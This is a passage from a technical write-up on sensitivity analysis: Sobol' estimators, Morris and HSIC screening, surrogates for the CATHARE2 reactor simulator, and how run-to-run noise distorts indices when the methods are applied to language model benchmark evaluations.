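| 3 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 10 to 15 (each) | 15 to 100 | below 0.002 | below 0.003 |

The agents tried five methods over three sessions. One run failed and gave all fifteen inputs the same index. In the others, inputs 1 to 6 dominated and inputs 7 to 15 were negligible. This division is reasonable, but a strict analyst might object because input 7 has a total index of 0.015, above the common cutoff of 0.01. The nine discarded inputs also have a group total index of 0.036, so fixing them all at random values would produce an average error of about 7% of the variance.

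With 25,000 samples, the Sobol' runs returned negative first-order and total indices for inputs 8 to 15 in every session. A share of variance cannot be negative, and Jansen's estimator, being a sum of squares, can never return a negative value. The runs must have used a different formula for the total index, presumably the default of UQpy, the software library that the agents worked with. UQpy's *Sobol indices*, the library's documentation page, gives Homma and Saltelli's formula as the default:

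$$S_i^{T} \approx 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(B)_j\, f(B_A^{(i)})_j - f_0^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(A)_j^2 - f_0^2}$$

Here $B_A^{(i)}$ is $B$ with column $i$ taken from $A$. If input $i$ has no effect, changing that column leaves the output the same, so the numerator is the variance estimated from $B$. The denominator is the variance estimated from $A$. Both estimates are close to the true variance, but the index is negative whenever the one from $B$ is larger. Every input's index uses the same two samples, so the estimates for all the weak inputs shift up or down together. This would explain why eight of them turned negative at once.

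For this function, the standard error of such an estimate is about 0.04 with 25,000 rows in each matrix, and larger if 25,000 is the total number of runs. That exceeds the true total indices of inputs 8 to 15, which are all below 0.01. For an input with no effect, the default formula for first-order indices has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.006 when $N$ is 25,000, which also exceeds the true first-order indices of these inputs.

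The agents correctly recognized the negative values as estimation noise and recommended more samples, but changing the formula would have helped far more. With Jansen's estimator, the standard error for input 8 would be about 0.001 with only 1,000 rows, while the default formula would need tens of millions of rows to match that. Software libraries have different defaults. SciML's *Sobol Method*, the documentation for a Julia library, lists Jansen's estimator as its default, so two analysts using different libraries could get very different results for the weak inputs, even with the same model and the same number of model runs.

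### Small indices and early rankings

Screening depends on estimating small indices accurately, but many formulas estimate these worst because they subtract two large, nearly equal numbers. Input 5 of the eight-input g-function is an example.

The problem gets worse when the mean output is large compared with its variation. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) discusses a three-input g-function with a mean of 27 and a variance of only about 1.4. With 256,000 samples, the original estimator gave more than twice the correct value for an input with a first-order index of 0.048. Benchmark scores often have a large mean relative to their variation too. In the two-by-two example the mean is 60 and the variance 36, so the squared mean is a hundred times the variance. Subtracting an approximate mean from every score before calculating the indices, as Sobol' recommended,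 removes much of the error and needs no extra model runs.

The first-order estimator given above does better than the original because it multiplies $f(B)$ by a difference that is small when the input is weak. But $f(B)$ is still large, so Owen replaced it with a second difference that is also small for a weak input. For the input with the index of 0.048, Owen's version was about 4,300 times as efficient, even after allowing for the extra runs. It can be slightly worse for large indices. In a second example with a smaller mean, the efficiency fell by about a quarter for an index of 0.165.

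Jansen's estimator already has this advantage, because its absolute error is smallest for the weakest inputs. If an input hardly matters, every difference in the sum is small, and so is its square. In the fifteen-input function with 1,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.04 for input 1 and 0.001 for input 8. Factor fixing needs only total indices, so it is easier than the reputation of small indices for being hard to estimate suggests, at least for a simulator without noise. In an AI evaluation, run-to-run noise adds to every squared difference and makes even an irrelevant input look influential.

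The first-order estimate for a weak input may exceed its total estimate, which is impossible for the true values. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the standard pair of formulas does not prevent this. Such a result is a warning sign that $N$ is too small for the first-order indices, although the total indices may still be accurate enough for screening.

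The ranking of the inputs usually stabilizes before the values of the indices do. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, distinguish three kinds of convergence: that of the index values, that of the ranking, and that of the division into influential and negligible inputs. They regard the values as stable when every index's 95% confidence interval is narrower than 0.05, and they estimate these intervals without new runs by resampling the existing ones. In their tests on three hydrological models, the ranking and the division could both stabilize before the values. They also cite a study that needed 12,000 rows for stable values but fewer than 2,000 to rank the most important inputs.

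Ranking inputs takes fewer rows than estimating their indices precisely, because the errors only need to be smaller than the gaps between inputs. In the fifteen-input function, the total indices of inputs 1 and 2 are 0.27 apart, and about 100 rows would usually put them in the right order. Narrowing the confidence interval for input 1 to 0.05 would take more than 10,000 rows. Inputs 13, 14 and 15 would take longer to put in order than the leading inputs, but their order doesn't matter if all three are going to be fixed. Inputs close to the cutoff, such as inputs 7 and 8 with a cutoff of 0.01, are hard to classify.

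Sarrazin and colleagues conclude that no single sample size suits every model. Analysts can instead increase $N$ in stages and stop once the sets of influential and negligible inputs no longer change.

### The Morris method

*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) proposes a screening method for models with many inputs. Like the local approach, the method changes one input at a time, but it repeats this from many random starting points, so the results do not depend on a single baseline.

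Each repetition is called a trajectory. It starts with a run at a random configuration. The analyst then changes one input by a fixed step $\Delta$ and runs the model again, keeps that change, changes a second input, and continues until every input has changed once. A trajectory takes $d + 1$ runs and gives one elementary effect for each input, which is the change in the output divided by the step:

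$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, x_d)}{\Delta}$$

For a categorical input, the effect is the change in the score when, say, one judge replaces another, since there is no step to divide by.

After $r$ trajectories, each input has $r$ elementary effects, which the analyst summarizes by the mean of their absolute values, $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. The mean $\mu^*$ measures how much the input matters overall. If $\sigma$ is near zero, the input has about the same effect everywhere. A large $\sigma$ means the effect varies across the input space, either because the input interacts with others or because the output responds to it nonlinearly.

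Morris originally used the plain mean of the effects, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. The g-function is an extreme case. In a common design, each input can take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a step of 2/3. Moving from 0 to 2/3 lowers the factor $g_i$ by exactly as much as moving from 1/3 to 1 raises it, so the plain mean would be close to zero even for the most influential input. A later improvement solves this problem by averaging the absolute values of the effects.

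The whole screen takes $r(d+1)$ runs. Analysts often use between 4 and 15 trajectories, though Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues used 200 for the fifteen-input function, which took 3,200 runs. Their screen divided the inputs in the same way as the Sobol' runs with 25,000 samples.

A Morris trajectory takes $d+1$ model runs, almost as many as the $d+2$ needed for each row with the hybrid matrices. The Morris method saves runs because analysts accept far fewer trajectories than rows. Saltelli and colleagues describe the two methods as close relatives. Each term in Jansen's sum also comes from changing one input while holding the rest fixed, but Jansen's estimator squares the resulting change in output, whereas $\mu^*$ uses its absolute value.

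A Morris screen can rank inputs differently from total indices because $\mu^*$ averages the absolute values of an input's effects, while the total index is based on their squares. In the two-by-two example, changing the template changes the score by 16 points with examples and by 0 without them, so $\mu^*$ is 8. Adding examples changes the score by 12 points under the first template and by −4 under the second, so $\mu^*$ is again 8, and $\sigma$ is also the same for both inputs. A Morris screen would therefore rank the two inputs equally, although the total index is 0.89 for the template and 0.56 for the few-shot setting. The template's index is higher because squaring gives more weight to its 16-point effect.

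A Morris screen also doesn't measure the share of the variance an input causes, so an analyst can't use the theorem on fixing inputs to get an expected error from its results. In the fifteen-input function, $\mu^*$ for input 8 is about a seventh of the value for input 1, while the total index is about a sixtieth. Someone who saw only the first ratio might hesitate to fix input 8. There is no standard cutoff for $\mu^*$, because its size depends on the units of the output, and Sarrazin and colleagues note that analysts usually choose a threshold for each case, with little guidance. A large $\sigma$ doesn't show whether an input interacts with others, or with which ones.

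### Screening inputs in groups

An analyst can also reduce the number of runs by treating several inputs as one group. In the scheme with $A$ and $B$, all the columns of a group are replaced together. Each group then needs only one hybrid matrix, so analyzing $g$ groups requires $N(g+2)$ runs. Jansen's estimator gives the total index of each group.

A group's total index is at least as large as any member's, so the analyst can fix the whole group if that index falls below the cutoff. Otherwise, at least one member may matter, and the analyst has to examine the group's members.

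Other forms of group screening go back to physical experiments. The review *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) covers several, including sequential bifurcation, which repeatedly splits an influential group in two until it isolates the important inputs. Methods that rely on average effects can miss a group in which one input raises the output and another lowers it. Total indices avoid this because, even if the two changes offset each other in some rows, the squared differences in the other rows remain.

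Puy and colleagues treated the conditions of their comparison as eight uncertain inputs, including the number of runs and the number of inputs of the test function. These two were correlated, which would have violated the assumption of independence, so they grouped them as one input. With the resulting seven inputs and 2,048 rows, the analysis took 2,048 × 9 = 18,432 simulations. Evaluators could likewise group a judge with its judging prompt if certain pairs usually occur together, since inputs within a group may depend on each other as long as the groups are independent.

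They then combined the inputs into three larger groups: the choices open to the analyst, the form of the function, and the sampling design. For Jansen's estimator, the form of the function alone explained about 20% of the variance in ranking accuracy. A group index like this shows how much of the uncertainty is outside the analyst's control, but it cannot show which of the group's four inputs was responsible.

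### The cost of an evaluation with twelve inputs

Suppose an evaluator wants to screen twelve inputs on a benchmark of 300 items. Four concern the prompt (such as the template and the number of examples), four how the model generates answers (such as the temperature), and four the scoring (such as the judge and the rule for extracting the final answer). Each configuration requires 300 calls to the model under test.

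| Method | Configurations | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 1,000 × 1,000, first-order indices only | 12,000,000 | 3.6 billion |
| Hybrid matrices, $N$ = 1,000, both indices | 14,000 | 4.2 million |
| Hybrid matrices, $N$ = 1,000, total indices only | 13,000 | 3.9 million |
| Three groups of four inputs, $N$ = 1,000, both indices | 5,000 | 1.5 million |
| Morris method, 50 trajectories | 650 | 195,000 |
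| Morris method, 10 trajectories | 130 | 39,000 |

A judge that is a language model adds another call for every answer, but evaluators can reuse saved answers when only the scoring changes. A row in the hybrid matrix for the judge has the same prompt and generation settings as the matching row of $A$, so evaluators can rescore the answers from $A$. With four scoring inputs, this reduces the 4.2 million calls to 3 million. This is rarely possible with simulators, because changing any parameter usually requires a complete new run.

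Grouping saves the most runs when most of the groups don't matter. If only one of the three groups is influential, the evaluator can keep the runs on $A$ and $B$ and add hybrid matrices for that group's four members, for a total of 9,000 configurations instead of the 14,000 needed to test every input separately. The total rises to 13,000 if two groups are influential and to 17,000 if all three are, which is more than separate testing would have needed. An evaluator should therefore put inputs that seem unimportant in the same group, rather than spreading them among the important ones.

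A surrogate could further reduce the number of model runs needed. Francom and Nachtsheim found that, for their ten-parameter strength model, a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as a direct calculation with two million.

The Morris screen with ten trajectories takes 39,000 calls, less than 1% of the number in the full analysis. The evaluator could instead use the same 130 configurations for Jansen's estimator, with 10 rows of $A$ and 10 rows of each of the twelve hybrid matrices, or about eleven configurations per input. Puy and colleagues found that Jansen's estimator ranked inputs well, with a correlation of about 0.9, when it had between 2 and 20 runs per input. The resulting indices would have wide confidence intervals, but they would be shares of variance, which the evaluator could compare with a cutoff and improve later by adding rows. For a first screen of an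 evaluation, this seems better than the Morris method. However, the functions in that comparison were free of noise, so an evaluator whose scores vary between identical runs will probably need more rows.

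## Screening the inputs of a nuclear reactor accident simulator

For a simulator with 27 uncertain inputs, the hybrid-matrix scheme with 1,000 rows needs 29,000 runs. Iooss and Marrel (2019), in *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, estimated the Sobol indices of such a simulator from 500 runs. They screened the inputs, fitted a surrogate that used the ones that passed, and treated the combined effect of the rest as noise, which they measured.

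### The simulator and its 500 runs

CATHARE2 is a French code that simulates the flow of water and steam in a nuclear reactor. Here it modeled a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the core heats up as water escapes. The simulation reproduced an experiment at a Japanese test facility, which is as tall as a reactor but has 1/48 of its volume and uses electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel. The output was the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the rods' outer casing reaches.

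The 27 inputs are coefficients that scale or shift the physical formulas in the code, such as those for heat transfer, condensation, and friction between steam and water. Each has a stated distribution (uniform, log-uniform, normal or log-normal), and all are independent.

Iooss and Marrel chose the 500 configurations with a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of every input into 500 equally likely intervals and places one run in each. They used a version that also spreads the runs evenly over small subsets of inputs, so the design still covers the remaining inputs well after screening removes some. They sampled the inputs from their actual distributions, so the 500 temperatures would be a usable random sample even if the surrogate was inaccurate.

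### Screening with a test of independence

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether runs with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outputs. For every pair of runs $a$ and $b$, the analyst computes how similar the two input values are:

$$K_{ab} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_a - x_b)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for equal values and approaches 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the input. The same formula applied to the outputs gives $L_{ab}$. The analyst then centers both tables so that every row and column averages zero, and takes the mean product of matching entries:

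$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} \tilde{K}_{ab}\,\tilde{L}_{ab}$$

With this choice of similarity, the true HSIC is zero only if the input and the output are independent. HSIC can therefore detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. Dividing the HSIC by the geometric mean of the input's HSIC with itself and the output's HSIC with itself scales it to between 0 and 1.

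An estimate from a finite sample is never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a test of independence. De Lozzo and Marrel (2014) give one for small samples in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis*. They leave the input values in place and assign each run an output drawn at random from the observed outputs, which destroys any relationship between input and output. Then they recompute HSIC. They repeat both steps many times and count how often the recomputed value exceeds the original. If that happens in less than, for example, 5% of the repetitions, they reject independence and keep the input. The test needs no new simulations, and the same runs can be used for every input.

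Iooss and Marrel selected 11 of the 27 inputs at the 10% level. When they varied the sample size between 300 and 500 runs, only two or three of the weakest selections changed.

The test needs enough runs to detect most of the influential inputs. On a test function with five influential and 50 inert inputs, De Lozzo and Marrel detected 39% of the influential ones with 25 runs, 70% with 50 and 96% with 100. The test also wrongly selected about 5% of the inert inputs, whatever the sample size. That was usually two or three of the 50, so even with 200 runs only 7% of the trials classified all 55 inputs correctly. These false positives do little harm, since they only add a few unnecessary inputs to the surrogate.

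A more serious problem is that the test checks each input separately. Suppose the output is 1 when two on-off inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Each input by itself is independent of the output, so its HSIC is zero, yet each has a total index of 1. HSIC can also rank inputs differently from Sobol indices. In one of De Lozzo and Marrel's examples, the second input acts only by changing the size of the first one's effect. The total indices are 1 for the first input and 0.80 for the second, but the second input's HSIC is more than three times the first's.

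### A surrogate for the mean and another for the spread

A Gaussian process surrogate assumes that nearby configurations have similar outputs, and estimates from the runs how quickly this similarity fades along each input. If $u$ is a new configuration and $\mathbf{y}$ the outputs of the existing runs, the prediction is

$$\hat{m}(u) = \mu + r(u)^{\top}\left(R + \tau^2 I\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu)$$

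Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $R$ contains the covariances between the runs, and $r(u)$ contains the covariances between the runs and the new configuration. The noise variance $\tau^2$, known as the nugget, lets the surrogate pass near the observed outputs rather than exactly through them. A second formula gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

Every input adds at least one parameter to estimate, and with dozens of inputs the numerical search becomes unreliable, which is why Iooss and Marrel screened the inputs. They then added the eleven inputs one at a time in order of HSIC, starting each search from the previous estimates. They judged the surrogate by its predictivity $Q^2$, the share of the output variance it explains in runs left out of the fitting.

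| Input | Normalized HSIC | $Q^2$ once added | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-water friction, hot legs | 0.39 | 0.60 | 59% |
| Minimum stable film temperature, core | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3% |
| Steam-water friction, steam generator inlet | 0.02 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Wall friction, break line | 0.02 | 0.79 | 8% |
| Seven others (each) | 0.01 | 0.87 after the last | 0% to 2% |

On 600 further runs that they had not used for fitting, $Q^2$ was 0.90.

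The sixteen dropped inputs had varied in all 500 runs, so two runs with identical values of the eleven retained inputs would still give different temperatures. Iooss and Marrel modeled this leftover variation instead of removing it. With $u$ now standing for the retained inputs, they estimated both the mean output $m(u) = E[y \mid u]$ and the variance around it, $s^2(u) = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid u)$:

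1. Fit a Gaussian process to the outputs, with the same noise everywhere.
2. Fit another Gaussian process to the squared errors of that fit, as an estimate of $s^2(u)$.
3. Refit the process for the mean, using $s^2(u)$ as the noise at each configuration.
4. Update the process for the variance from the new errors.

The result is a joint Gaussian process. It splits the output variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(m(u)) + E[s^2(u)]$$

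The last term, divided by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, is the total index of the dropped inputs as a group, which came to 9.7%. None of these inputs had shown a detectable effect individually, so inputs that each fail the test can still matter as a group. By the theorem on fixing inputs, fixing all sixteen at randomly chosen values would produce an average error of about 19% of the variance.

Some of the 9.7% may be surrogate error, because the process for the variance is fitted to all the errors of the process for the mean, regardless of their cause. The figure is still a useful check on the screening. If HSIC had missed a pair of inputs that act only together, their effect would appear as a large residual. The residual alone would not be enough to identify which inputs were responsible, or how much of their effect came from interactions with the retained ones.

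### The indices and the 95% quantile

Computing the Sobol indices then took tens of thousands of surrogate predictions, which run in seconds. The eleven first-order indices sum to 85%, and interactions between hot-leg friction and two other inputs add 4%. Hot-leg friction dominates because steam drags on the water in these pipes and keeps it from flowing back to cool the core. Its effect levels off once the friction coefficient exceeds about 2. The Sobol indices also corrected the HSIC ranking, which had placed the film temperature second. Its first-order index is only 3%, compared with 8% for each of the two inputs that HSIC ranked just below it.

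For a safety case, engineers care more about how hot the rods could get than about the variance. Iooss and Marrel therefore estimated the 95% quantile, the temperature that 95% of possible outcomes stay below.

| Method | 95% quantile | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 runs, without a surrogate | 746.8 °C | 736.7 to 747.4 |
| Surrogate's mean prediction only | about 736 °C | none |
| Full surrogate, constant noise | 747.1 °C | 742.9 to 751.3 |
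| Full surrogate, varying noise | 741.5 °C | 738.8 to 744.2 |
| All 1,100 runs (reference) | 742.3 °C | not reported |

The mean prediction underestimates the quantile because it smooths out the extremes and leaves out the variation due to the dropped inputs. For the full estimates, Iooss and Marrel simulated many response surfaces consistent with the 500 runs, noise included, and computed the quantile of each. The version with varying noise came closest to the reference, with an interval about half as wide as the one from the runs alone. The remaining difference of 0.8 °C means little because the reference is itself uncertain by a few degrees.

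The approach has also worked on larger problems, with some simplification. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2020) applied it to two full reactor models with 96 and 97 inputs, using 889 and 1,000 runs. A little over twenty inputs passed the test in each case. To reduce the risk of discarding something important, the surrogate also included several borderline inputs in a coarser form, with one shared parameter for how quickly their influence fades. It treated the remaining inputs as noise of constant size, because there were too few runs to model how the noise varied with the inputs. Predictivity was about 0.8. Adding all the remaining inputs brought no detectable improvement, and the researchers suspected that irregular behavior in the code explained part of the variation the surrogate missed.

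### Fixing the dropped inputs instead

The more common approach is to fix the dropped inputs and build the surrogate as if they did not exist. Vohra, Alexanderian and colleagues (2018) did this with a screen based on derivatives. If an input has a continuous distribution and the output is differentiable, its average squared derivative limits its total index:

$$S_i^{T} \le \frac{C_i}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\, E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

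The constant $C_i$ depends on the input's distribution, and is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform input between $a$ and $b$. For the screening, Vohra and colleagues divided each input's score by the sum of all the scores instead of by the variance. The result is easy to compare across inputs but is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit.

Their main application was a model of hydrogen ignition with 19 uncertain reaction rates. Derivatives at five to ten random points were enough to separate the important rates from the others. Estimating these derivatives by changing each input slightly takes 100 to 200 runs. They kept four rates for a fuel-rich mixture and three for a fuel-lean one, and surrogates built on those rates were accurate to within 1.8% and 3.1%, respectively, when all 19 rates varied. Iooss and Marrel could not easily have used this screen, because CATHARE2 does not supply derivatives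 and estimating them would have taken 28 runs per point.

These percentages are relative to the size of the output, not its variance. If the ignition delay had a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, a 3.1% error, when squared, would be roughly 10% of the variance, about as much as the sixteen dropped inputs contributed in the CATHARE2 study.

Fixing inputs can also hide the resulting error. For a seven-input formula for water flow through a borehole, Vohra and colleagues built one surrogate with five inputs and another with four. The four-input surrogate did better in cross-validation, which tests predictions on training runs left out one at a time. But when all seven inputs varied, its error was 5.5%, compared with 1.1% for the five-input surrogate. Cross-validation could not detect the effect of the dropped inputs because the training runs held them constant.

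A small error of this kind may be acceptable in optimization, where the goal is to find good settings quickly. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* reports an example from a simulated DNA production process with 18 inputs. An optimizer that fixed every input with a total index below 0.01 found slightly higher operating costs than one that could adjust all 18. Fixing inputs is riskier when estimating a 95% quantile, because it narrows the output range, which tends to make the accident look milder.

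### Sobol indices from polynomial coefficients

Vohra and colleagues used a polynomial chaos expansion as their surrogate, which gives the Sobol indices without any further sampling. It writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{P} c_k \Psi_k(x)$$

Each $\Psi_k$ is a product of one-input polynomials, whose family depends on the input's distribution. For example, uniform inputs use Legendre polynomials and normal inputs use Hermite polynomials. As in the Sobol decomposition, the product of any two different terms averages to zero, so the variance is the sum of $c_k^2 E[\Psi_k^2]$ over all terms except the constant. Alexanderian proves that adding up these summands for the terms that contain only input $i$ and dividing by the variance gives the first-order index of the expansion. Including every term in which input $i$ appears instead gives the total index.

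The two-by-two evaluation example works the same way. Let $t$ be 1 for the first template and −1 for the second, and let $e$ be 1 with few-shot examples and −1 without. The four scores are exactly $60 + 4t + 2e + 4te$. Squaring the coefficients gives variances of 16 for the template, 4 for the few-shot setting and 16 for the interaction, as before.

The difficulty is the number of coefficients, which is $(d+p)!/(d!\,p!)$ for $d$ inputs and polynomials up to degree $p$. At degree 3, there are 35 coefficients with four inputs, 364 with eleven and 4,060 with 27. An ordinary regression cannot estimate 4,060 coefficients from 500 runs. Vohra and colleagues used a sparse regression, which assumes that most coefficients are zero, but with all 19 reaction rates the error stopped falling as they added runs. With four rates, 60 runs brought the error below 0.00001 of the variance.

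### Influential combinations of inputs

All these methods keep some inputs and drop others, but a model may depend on every input through only a few combinations of them. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, use the example $f = e^{0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2}$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The output depends only on the single number $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, but the total index of $x_2$ is 0.16, so fixing $x_2$ at a random value would produce an average error of 32% of the variance.

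An active subspace is a set of such directions. To find it, an analyst averages the products of the partial derivatives over the input distribution:

$$C = E\left[\nabla f(x)\, \nabla f(x)^{\top}\right]$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along its direction. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the analyst can build a surrogate using only their directions. In the exponential example, one eigenvalue is zero because the output does not change along $(0.3, -0.7)$. The diagonal of $C$ contains the average squared derivatives that Vohra and colleagues used for screening, and the other entries contain the information about combinations of inputs.

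*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) reports that the eigenvalues fall off quickly in many high-dimensional applications, though this is not guaranteed. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) gives the example of $f = x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$ with every input uniform between −1 and 1, where all the eigenvalues are equal and no direction can be dropped.

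The directions are also harder to interpret and use. An engineer can measure one friction coefficient more precisely, but may not know how to use a weighted sum of eleven. Constantine and Diaz therefore convert the directions back into a score for each input. On two small engineering models, these scores ranked the inputs in much the same order as Sobol indices did.

Any such ranking reflects the inputs' average influence over the whole input space. For the function $e^{0.7x_1^2x_2 + 0.3x_2}$, Zou and Lewis found that $x_2$ was slightly more influential overall, but $x_1$ was more influential in 2,187 of 10,000 small regions. Similarly, if a model developer always uses low temperatures, the inputs that matter in that range could differ from those that matter across the full range.

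### What carries over to an AI evaluation

The CATHARE2 study benefited from numerical inputs with stated distributions, a mostly smooth response, and a simulator that always gives the same output for the same inputs. AI evaluations only partly share these properties.

Temperature and the number of examples are numerical, but judges, templates and harnesses have no natural numerical scale. Standard Gaussian processes, ordinary polynomials and active subspaces all need one. HSIC is more flexible because an evaluator can define two runs as similar if they use the same judge and dissimilar otherwise. The screening step is therefore easier to apply to AI evaluations than the surrogate.

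Evaluators also have to choose the input distributions themselves, as the nuclear engineers did. In the full reactor models, the engineers knew only the possible ranges of the inputs that described the accident scenario, such as the size of the break. Marrel and colleagues looked for the values of these inputs that made a very high temperature most likely while the other inputs varied at random. An evaluator could treat the system prompt the same way and look for the versions that make unsafe answers most likely.

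A surrogate can work well even when the simulator's output doesn't change smoothly with its inputs. The CATHARE2 temperatures clustered around two values, probably because of a threshold in the flow of water and steam, but the surrogate still explained 90% of the variance. In AI evaluations, a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of items may well change gradually with sampling temperature, even though the result on each pass-or-fail item can't.

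The largest difference is that CATHARE2 has no run-to-run noise, so any variance the retained inputs don't explain comes from the dropped inputs or from surrogate error. In an evaluation, the unexplained variance also includes randomness in the model's answers. The joint Gaussian process can handle this, since statisticians first developed it for simulators with random outputs, but it would combine noise and the effect of dropped inputs into a single figure. To separate them, the evaluator has to run some configurations more than once. If 30% of the total variance is unexplained and repeated runs show that noise makes up 20% of the total, the dropped inputs and surrogate error together account for the other 10%.

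## Run-to-run noise in language model benchmarks

Unlike CATHARE2, a language model that samples its answers may score 71% on one run and 68% on the next with the same settings. An evaluator who ignores this noise will conclude that inputs with no effect are influential.

Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, write the output of a noisy simulator as

$$y(x) = M(x) + v$$

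where $M(x)$ is the average output for configuration $x$ and $v$ is noise that averages zero. For a benchmark, $M(x)$ is the score the model would average over endlessly many runs. The size of the noise may itself depend on $x$.

### Three ways to define the indices

An analyst can compute the indices of $M(x)$, compute separate indices for each seed, or treat the random seed as one more input with its own indices and interactions. Zhu and Sudret (2020) compare these three options in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*.

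How the seed is treated can change which input looks important. Zhu and Sudret use the example $y = x_1 + x_2 z$, where $z$ is the noise and all three variables are independent and standard normal. Averaged over the noise, the output is $x_1$, so $x_1$ has an index of 1 and $x_2$ an index of 0. If the seed counts as an input, $x_1$ explains half the variance, and $x_2$ has a first-order index of 0 but a total index of 0.5, because it interacts with the seed. For a fixed seed, the index of $x_2$ is $z^2/(1+z^2)$, so $x_2$ is the more important input for about a third of all seeds. The sampling temperature of a language model would behave like $x_2$ if it changed the spread of the scores but not their average.

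First-order indices always rank the inputs in the same order, whether they are computed for the expected score $M(x)$ or for the score of a single run with the seed treated as an input. Both versions have $\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_i])$ in the numerator and differ only in whether the denominator includes noise. An evaluator who wants to know which settings shift the expected score needs the indices of $M(x)$, but can observe only noisy runs.

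### How noise distorts the indices

Let $D$ be the variance of $M(x)$ across configurations and $\sigma^2$ the average noise variance, and suppose the noise is independent between runs. If the evaluator runs each configuration $R$ times and averages the scores, the noise left in each average has variance $\sigma^2/R$. The variance of the averages is therefore too large by that amount:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = D + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

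Jansen's estimator takes half the mean squared difference between two runs that differ only in input $i$. Call the two configurations $x$ and $x'$, with noise $v$ and $v'$. The cross product averages zero, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(y(x) - y(x'))^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(M(x) - M(x'))^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(v - v')^2\right] = D_i^{T} + \sigma^2$$

Here $D_i^{T}$ is the variance that involves input $i$. The last term is $\sigma^2$ because $v$ and $v'$ are independent. With single runs, the estimator adds the whole noise variance to every input's contribution.

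Suppose a model answers about 70% of items correctly and every run uses 300 fresh items. The noise variance is $0.7 \times 0.3/300 = 0.0007$, or 7 squared percentage points. Suppose also that the expected score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, so $D = 4$. An input that does nothing then appears to have a total index of $7/(4+7) = 0.64$. This is above all the usual cutoffs, so the evaluator would fix no inputs.

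Noise instead makes first-order estimates too low. Their numerator comes from products of separate runs, so independent noise averages out there, but it remains in the denominator. Kouye and Mazo (2022) show in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* that with $R$ repeats the estimate converges to the true index multiplied by $D/(D + \sigma^2/R)$. The table applies both results to an inert input and to one that explains half of $D$ without interactions.

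| Runs per configuration | Inert input, total index | Half of $D$, first-order index | Half of $D$, total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| True value | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With single runs, the gap between 0.18 and 0.82 looks like a strong interaction, although the input has none. Bringing the inert input's index below a cutoff of 0.01 would take 174 runs per configuration.

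Switching to Homma and Saltelli's formula doesn't help, because it also gives 0.64 on average. The hybrid run changes the seed as well as the input, so both formulas correctly estimate the total index of the input and the seed as a group.

A dummy input, here a second run of the matrix $A$ with nothing changed, can separate the two. With $T_i$ for the estimate of input $i$ and $T_0$ for that of the dummy, the corrected index is

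$$S_i^{T} = \frac{T_i - T_0}{1 - T_0}$$

For the input that explains half of $D$, this correctly gives $(0.82 - 0.64)/(1 - 0.64) = 0.5$. The correction requires one additional matrix of runs, whereas running everything ten times still gives an inert input an index of 0.15.

The correction removes the bias but not the sampling error. With 1,000 rows and roughly normal noise, the corrected index of an inert input has a standard error of about 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.01 would be meaningless.

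### Noise from items and noise from answers

Part of the 7 squared points comes from which items the evaluator happened to draw, and part from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their sum total noise. If $A(q, \epsilon)$ is a model's score on item $q$ with seed $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_q\left(E_\epsilon[A]\right) + E_q\left[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon(A)\right]$$

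This is a Sobol decomposition with two inputs, the item and the seed. Dividing the data noise by the total noise gives the first-order index of the item, and dividing the prediction noise by the total noise gives the total index of the seed.

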